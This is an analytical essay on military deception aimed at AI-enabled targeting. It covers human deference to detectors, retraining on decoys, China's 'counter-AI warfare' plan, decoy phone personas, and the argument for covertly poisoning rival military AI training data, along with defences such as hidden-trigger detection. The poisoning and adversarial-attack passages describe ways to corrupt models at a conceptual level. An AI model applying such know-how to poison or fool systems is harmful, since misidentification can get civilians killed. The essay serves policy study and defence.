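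The largest military experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real Israeli targeting system with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

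This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence that they would reject a decoy, because willingness to strike doesn't show how well someone can spot a false target. Striking a dummy gun in an empty field would also put few civilians at risk, so reviewers might be less cautious than they were in the most dangerous scenarios. If a decoy produces consistent false data across several sensors, showing reviewers more detail could make the decoy more convincing.

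Professionals who read images can defer heavily to AI. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to be wrong on some scans. On those scans, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, and from nearly 80% to 45% among very experienced ones. Judging how suspicious a scan looks is harder and more ambiguous than the cadets' task of comparing wing shapes with a guide, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Military images are often ambiguous too.

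People help most when they have information the software lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the context did. An analyst who only re-examines the photograph may likewise add little to the detector's result, while one who knows that the enemy moved its launchers away yesterday has a real chance of catching the decoy.

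The kind of output the reviewer has to check also matters. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the U.S. Army War College, Pfaff (2026) points out that if a model reports a tank, a person can check the report against the sensor data. If a model predicts what the enemy will do next, there may be nothing to check the prediction against. Pfaff thinks people will then judge it almost entirely by how well it fits their own experience, which can reinforce their biases. If so, Magruder's principle would still apply at the end of the pipeline.

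### Distrust after an error

Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions and concluded that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. Rejecting the software can do as much harm as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues cite the U.S. warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

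Visible mistakes can cause such distrust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* describes three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of an army training area, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy until they saw it make errors. *Learning From the Slips of Others* summarises research showing that errors stand out more on tasks people find easy, and that the first failure has an especially strong effect on how people use a system afterwards. A detector that reports an obvious rubber tank as real could therefore lose more trust than one that misses a well-hidden launcher, even if the miss is more serious.

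This gives some support to Askew and Salinas's suggestion of using false signals to make an enemy doubt its own AI. But false alarms don't always reduce trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used a simulated target-recognition system and found no difference in trust between versions with high and low false-alarm rates when overall reliability was the same. Telling people the rate in advance increased their trust. Analysts who are warned to expect decoys might therefore lose less confidence in their AI when decoys appear.

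Trust also changes from one case to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) had 75 people rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials, and found that the outcome of a trial influenced their ratings. This may favour the deceiver. If an army shoots at a decoy and believes it has destroyed a launcher, the analysts may trust the detector more.

False alarms can do harm without changing anyone's beliefs, because someone has to check them. In earlier research summarised by Matzen and colleagues, people did a second task while monitoring an automated system. Frequent false alarms slowed them down and caused more errors, even on correct alerts. These results support Maurin's hypothesis that decoys can use up an analyst's attention before the analyst rejects them, though none of the participants were looking for decoys.

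Obvious decoys may also make reviewers more alert. Matzen and colleagues ran another experiment with 587 people, some of whom used a model that was right 90% of the time. These people caught more of the model's false alarms, and spent longer checking them, when false alarms made up a larger share of its errors. A deceiver who uses many poor decoys could therefore help the enemy's analysts notice the good ones.

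### Retraining on decoys

An army that recognises a decoy can use pictures of it to retrain the detector. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth outlined how a model is trained on labelled data and people then use its detections. If analysts return their corrections as new labels, the next version of the model can learn from the enemy's deceptions.

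In the decoy example, suppose retraining reduces the decoy's chance of passing the detector from 90% to 20%. Its chance of passing the whole chain then falls from 27% to 6% with an independent reviewer, and from 43% to about 10% with one who defers. A decoy that had worked for months against separate groups of analysts might stop working everywhere on the same day.

No one seems to have published a test of retraining a military detector on confirmed decoys. In the closest tests, Stein and colleagues' vehicle detector and RAND's simulated radar detector both improved after retraining. But *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* found that models trained to resist one attack often overfitted to it, and that training a combined model against attacks on one sensor made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. If decoys behave similarly, retraining would shorten the time a particular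 decoy works but give little protection against the next design.

Retraining helps much less against hiding, because people can't correct misses they haven't noticed. For example, the army may have photographed a hidden launcher many times and labelled every photograph as empty ground.

The labels for decoys can be wrong too. Of every 100 decoys in the example, 45 get past the detector and the second sensor and reach the reviewer. Suppose the army retrains its detector on the labels the reviewer gives those 45.

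| Reviewer | Labelled as real launchers | Labelled as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 27 | 18 |
| Defers to the software | 43 | 2 |

The deferential reviewer lets more decoys through and also removes most of the examples that would have helped the detector reject them. The next version of the detector trains on 43 pictures of decoys labelled as launchers. It may therefore label decoys of that design as launchers with higher confidence, which would give the reviewer even more reason to trust it. This resembles data poisoning, except that the army mislabels its own data.

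Nobody appears to have measured this cycle with decoys, but an army can break it. Photographs taken after a strike may show torn rubber instead of burnt metal, and capturing a decoy confirms that it is fake. Someone then has to correct the old labels, including those on all the decoys of the same design that nobody fired at.

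## What deception planners are changing

Armed forces have started to plan deceptions with automated analysis in mind. The public evidence consists mostly of doctrine, requests to industry, sales catalogues and articles in professional journals. These sources are good evidence of what practitioners think must change, but few report results. Together they call for six changes.

| Change | Most advanced public evidence | Main difficulty |
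|---|---|---|
| Match several signatures at once | Exercises in which people checked the targets | Cost |
| Keep a false pattern consistent over time | Requests for prototypes | Small slips add up |
| Shape in peacetime what an enemy's models learn | Proposals | Almost no feedback before a war |
| Flood the system with false alarms | Decoy drones in Ukraine | Noise also affects the deceiver |
| Undermine the enemy's trust in its AI | Proposals | The enemy's reaction is unpredictable |
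| Still give the commander a believable story | Long experience of war | Knowing what the commander expects |

### China's counter-AI scheme

The Chinese military has published the most complete plan. Defense One reports that the plan, for "counter-AI warfare", divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and sets out ways to attack each. PLA Daily argued in May 2025 that attacking all three at once is the most reliable method.

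Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can make one vehicle resemble another, even in its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses, or manoeuvres unlike those it was trained on. Attacks on computing power include physical strikes on data centres and communication links, and producing enough electromagnetic noise to overload the enemy's computers.

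The scheme is less new than its name suggests, because much of the work against data is camouflage and decoys. The Chinese products that Defense One connects with it include camouflage nets, smoke generators, radar reflectors and inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Most of these would also appeal to a buyer concerned only about human analysts. Other companies sell equipment that generates false radar targets or jams communications. Tencent Cloud and RealAI sell software that attacks a customer's own model to find its faults, and customers could also learn from it how to attack someone else's. A catalogue listing shows that a company expects buyers, but it is not evidence that the product fools a detector.

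Attacking algorithms is the hardest part. Chinese military analysts urge planners to test how an enemy's algorithms make decisions, but planners would need the algorithms or a good substitute to do so. RAND's researchers found that substitutes worked well on tiny digital images, but their printed patches failed outdoors even when the researchers had full knowledge of the detectors.

Iran has already attacked data centres in wartime. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted banking and consumer services. The strikes do not show that losing a data centre would slow a military AI system, which might have copies elsewhere.

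### Matching several signatures at once

Many planners now want decoys that deceive several kinds of sensor. In the Modern War Institute essay, Phelps tells staffs to work out which sensors an enemy will use to check a story, then give each one evidence that fits. Phelps also recommends cheap decoys that combine radar reflectors, heat sources and 3D-printed shapes. Pikner, in Military Review, wants deception units to reproduce a real formation's social media posts and commercial contracts as well as its equipment, so that a fictitious brigade would appear to order food and fuel.

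With this approach, the deceiver needs to know relatively little about the enemy's model. A computed patch exploits quirks of particular detectors, whereas an object with the same shape, heat, radar echo and radio signals as a real gun should fool any detector that relies on those cues. The deceiver mostly needs to know how its own units appear to sensors. Pikner proposes teams that would record everything American formations emit, in exercises and on deployment abroad.

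In *Operations & Logistics Susceptibility*, a request to industry, the U.S. Air Force sought a study of whether software could show units the patterns in their publicly available information. The Air Force was partly concerned about civilian contractors, who can reveal a secret mission they know nothing about by turning up and generating signals nearby.

A planner who doesn't know which cues the enemy's model uses has to copy as many as possible. Each cue takes equipment and people to copy, and each adds another chance of a mistake that contradicts the other cues.

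The best public result is still the artillery exercise in Germany, in which people, not image-recognition software, apparently checked the inflatable guns. The brigade was one of three that the Army uses to test new equipment and methods, and TWZ quotes its commander as saying the Army was still trying to learn more about electronic warfare and adapt to it.

Defenders can add a sensor that the deception isn't designed to fool, or train their models on decoys. Defense One mentions a 2024 Chinese study that described a method for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Both measures also cost money, and the camera-and-radar experiments showed that one misleading sensor may still determine a learned fusion model's output.

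### Keeping a false pattern going

A decoy that looks real in one photograph may still show the wrong pattern of activity over a month, and software can compare a month of records more easily than an analyst can. Phone data make this problem urgent. Sherman (2026) writes that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received reports of an adversary using commercial location data to track and target U.S. troops. The adversary was probably Iran, and this was the first known case of its kind.

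The Pentagon has asked industry for decoy devices on which AI "personas" generate phone signals that mimic the behaviour of real people, according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026). The decoys are meant to mask "digital exhaust", the location data, device numbers and other records that phones give off automatically. The Pentagon warned that an enemy can use these records to learn a unit's daily routine and notice departures from it, such as preparations for a mission. An enemy can also find a sensitive building from a cluster of phones, or from a period when they all go quiet.

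Each device must run at least two personas, and eventually four or more. It should weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours on its battery. The Pentagon envisions one version the size of a Wi-Fi router for a team and another the size of a puck for one person. The personas must at least defeat basic traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from who transmits, when and where. The eventual goal is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI.

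Applications closed on 21 October 2026. The first phase covers only a design and algorithms, and the second covers a prototype, so the request shows what the Pentagon wants but not whether it can work.

Some arithmetic suggests why length matters. Suppose a persona has a 2% chance each day of doing something that exposes it, and that the days are independent:

chance of lasting n days = 0.98ⁿ

The deception has an 87% chance of lasting a week, a 55% chance of lasting 30 days and a 16% chance of lasting 90 days. Hiding a short move is therefore much easier than maintaining a false headquarters for three months.

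Planners also get poor feedback, because an enemy who has spotted a persona can ignore it without revealing that they know. The Pentagon can test the devices on its own tracking software, but an enemy may have different data, including years of genuine phone histories for comparison. A captured device might reveal habits that every persona shares. AI agents became much better at recognising open-source honeypots once they had a list of tell-tale signs, and knowing these shared habits could similarly help an enemy recognise personas.

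The U.S. Air Force wants the same kind of consistency in computer networks. In *AI/ML Generated Decoy Networks*, it asked for decoys that simulate users, data and data flows, and that keep changing as real networks do.

Drones may help with battlefield decoys. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. Drones are probably attractive partly because they can move without putting a crew at risk. Phelps warns that an enemy who watches continuously will eventually see through the deception of any unit that stays still, and a stationary dummy has the same problem. But the concept of operations only describes how the Army plans to use drones, so it doesn't show whether the enemy would be deceived. Drones used as bait are also unavailable for scouting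 or attack.

Deception already required a steady routine before AI. In 1941, according to Military Times, Japan used decoy radio signals to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home while it sailed for Pearl Harbor. Planners must now keep more details consistent. Defenders can keep longer records and look for phones with no history or with activity too regular for a person.

### Shaping what an enemy's models learn

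To train a detector for American vehicles, an enemy has to collect examples of them, mostly in peacetime. Pikner proposes to influence those examples by controlling what units show during exercises and deployments. A detector trained on misleading examples would look for the wrong signs in a war.

Pikner recommends that units not routinely practise everything they would do to hide. If American troops always cut their radio emissions in exercises, the enemy would learn to search for other signs of their presence, some of which might be impossible to hide. He would therefore save many of these measures for a real crisis, although the Army usually trains as it intends to fight. Phelps similarly wants to use deception in peacetime to stop an enemy from learning what normal activity looks like.

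The Australian essay in The Forge proposes starving an enemy's AI of data by creating "data deserts" through jamming, false signals, radio silence and the removal of military information from public websites. It describes the idea as usable now, without any technological breakthrough. The Pentagon's point about phones that go quiet is a serious objection, since a small patch of silence around a base may show the enemy where to look. Silence over a large area of sea would reveal much less.

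Peacetime shaping gives planners little feedback. An enemy doesn't publish its training data, so the first clear test of the deception may be the opening week of a war. By then the enemy will be collecting wartime pictures, and it may need only a few to adapt. Stein and colleagues improved their detector's handling of one kind of cover by tuning an image editor on only 14 pairs of images. Shaping can also reduce readiness, because troops who seldom practise hiding may do it badly. It seems most promising for new equipment, because an enemy has few pictures of it.

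Defenders rely on data provenance, a record of where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. According to Defense One, recent Chinese guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data. Provenance records can expose an altered file, but they can't show that a genuine photograph depicts a misleading exercise. Defenders still need someone to ask whether the unit in the picture was behaving normally.

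### Corrupting the data itself

Breaking into the enemy's data is more aggressive than misleading its cameras. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the rise of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, and that this could profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rival military AI before any war. Computer intrusion or human agents would be used to do this. The aim is to make the resulting models more likely to misidentify American equipment.

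Conti would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. Conti thinks the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations outside a conflict, but that planners should still follow its principles by corrupting only military systems (distinction), avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and acting only when they expect a concrete military advantage (necessity).

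Lawyers disagree about whether data can be a lawful military target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that it can, and gives a digital weapons log as an example. It treats data with both civilian and military uses as a harder case, such as a commercial database that an enemy uses to attack soldiers and their families. The location data reported in the Middle East closely fit this description. Corrupting them might protect troops, but would also affect the civilian services that depend on them. Physical attacks on the Gulf data centres raise the same problem.

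A corrupted model could also get the wrong people killed. If it learns to mistake military vehicles for civilian ones, it may also make the reverse mistake and select a civilian lorry as a target. Conti accepts that poisoning could lead to physical destruction, and wants planners to limit its effects to clearly defined military situations. But Conti also says that corruption can only "statistically increase the likelihood" of a misidentification, so an attacker could hardly guarantee that the model would make no unintended errors.

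Conti raises several other risks. If a poisoned system harmed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States. Rivals are developing similar attacks, and American systems are vulnerable because they use open-source, commercial and foreign data. An enemy might also keep using a system it knew was faulty. Conti thinks the United States would still benefit from the system's poorer performance, but civilians near its targets would bear much of the risk.

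Conti calls poisoning relatively cheap for the attacker and expensive to detect. That seems to leave out the cost of gaining access, since Conti rates a compromised engineer inside the enemy's program as both the surest route and the most difficult. The attacker would also get little feedback on whether the poisoning had worked. No public case shows the method working against a military system, though a successful covert operation would probably stay secret.

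Two American research programs address these attacks. DARPA's GARD works on resisting manipulated inputs, and TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm, works on finding hidden triggers. Armies can also check their training data for anomalies, but these checks flag good images too. In a hypothetical collection of a million images, 100 are corrupt. A check that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good images will flag about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one flagged image in a hundred is corrupt. The army could discard everything flagged and lose only about 1% of its data, but the discarded images may include the unusual ones the model most needs to learn from, such as those of camouflaged vehicles.

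### Flooding the system

An army can also hide by adding background signals that make its real ones harder to pick out. Small Wars Journal reports that Major General Paul Stanton, who commands the U.S. Army's cyber training centre, leads efforts to field decoys and other devices that "raise the noise floor" around friendly forces in this way. The Chinese scheme for saturating enemy computers has a similar aim.

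Of the six changes, flooding probably requires the least knowledge of the enemy's model, and planners get some feedback when the enemy fires at decoys. Flooding also has the best evidence from war. Russia's decoy drones have drained Ukrainian resources, whether or not they fooled operators or software.

But the noise can also cause trouble for the side that makes it. Chinese planners want to overload the enemy while their own forces keep a clear picture, which is difficult if both sides use the same frequencies. Noise around a force also reveals its rough location, unless the deceiver spreads the noise much more widely.

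The Forge recommends a stranger kind of flooding called "inverse logic", which presents the enemy's AI with unexpected things, such as decoys that fit no category and drones that imitate flocks of birds. This might confuse software that looks for anomalies. But a detector trained to find launchers and tanks may raise no alarm for a decoy that resembles neither.

Defenders can require a second sensor to confirm each alarm, or retrain the software on decoys they have recovered. Defense One also recommends keeping safe fallbacks so a unit can carry on when its AI becomes unreliable.

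### Undermining trust

Some planners hope to make an enemy doubt its own AI. Pikner expects an army to trust its software until a serious failure. By then its human analysts may have lost skill and standing, leaving the army without a good alternative. Conti thinks distrust could make the enemy hesitate and force it back to slower human judgement. The Forge makes this loss of confidence a main goal for Australia, which can't match the AI spending of larger powers.

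This aim conflicts with misleading deception, which works only if the enemy believes its system's output. The enemy also has to discover some errors before it loses trust in the system, and each error it finds gives it an example for retraining. A planner might avoid the conflict by misleading the enemy first and encouraging doubt only after the battle, when the deception is no longer needed.

The effect would be hard to confirm from outside, because a slower enemy response might come from distrust, damaged radios or a cautious general. Experiments on trust don't help much either, since false alarms reduced trust in some studies but not in others.

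Doubt can also be dangerous to the side that creates it. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that the leader of U.S. Special Operations forces has warned of this. A commander who no longer trusts the warning system may wait for better evidence or fire early out of fear.

Training is the main defence. Chinese military writers want commanders to face deceptions in simulations and practise overruling bad advice from a machine. Instructors would record when an officer overrides a faulty algorithm and ask why. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training for American commanders and operators, and purchasing standards that require systems to be reliable and easy to monitor.

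### A story for the commander

Planning to deceive human commanders has changed least. Phelps still wants staffs to begin by deciding what the enemy commander should believe. One historical example in Phelps's essay is Operation Bertram, before the Second Battle of El Alamein in 1942. The British built a dummy water pipeline to suggest a slow build-up in the south, and disguised tanks as supply lorries under canvas. Rommel misjudged both the place and the time of the attack.

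A modern detector might have failed to recognise the covered tanks and traced the pipeline accurately, but neither result would have included a date for the attack. Someone had to infer the date from the pace of the work, and an officer or a forecasting program could make the same mistake today.

Defense One (2025) argues that one of the most effective ways to deceive people is to get them to deceive themselves. This still requires knowing what the target expects, and Pikner warns that a ruse that fools Americans may not fool an opponent with a different military culture. Automated analysis therefore adds to the planner's work, because the evidence has to get through the software and also fit what the person reading the result expects.

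Planners can get better feedback by trying to provoke an enemy action that they will be able to see. Pikner wants false targets to provoke an enemy into switching on its radars and moving hidden missile launchers into firing positions, so that American sensors could find them. The planner would then know that the deception had worked, but not whether a model or an officer had made the mistake.

Practitioners disagree about who should carry out deception. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* proposes dedicated units modelled on the "ghost army" of the Second World War. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) recommends training small units and encouraging their young leaders to invent ruses. Pikner would give the task to a field army headquarters that studies one opponent for years. Dolan thinks ordinary battalions already have much of what they need but haven't practised using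 it.

Training existing units is probably the cheapest option, and it suits ruses that need to last only a few hours. But software that combines reports from a whole front could detect when one battalion's false story contradicts another's. That is a good reason to keep the doctrine of central control for any deception that must last for weeks.

Defense One recommends giving the opposing forces in American exercises both AI reconnaissance and deception equipment, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. Analysts would then practice against decoys with their software. Planners could also learn which decoys fool American models, although an opponent's models might respond differently.
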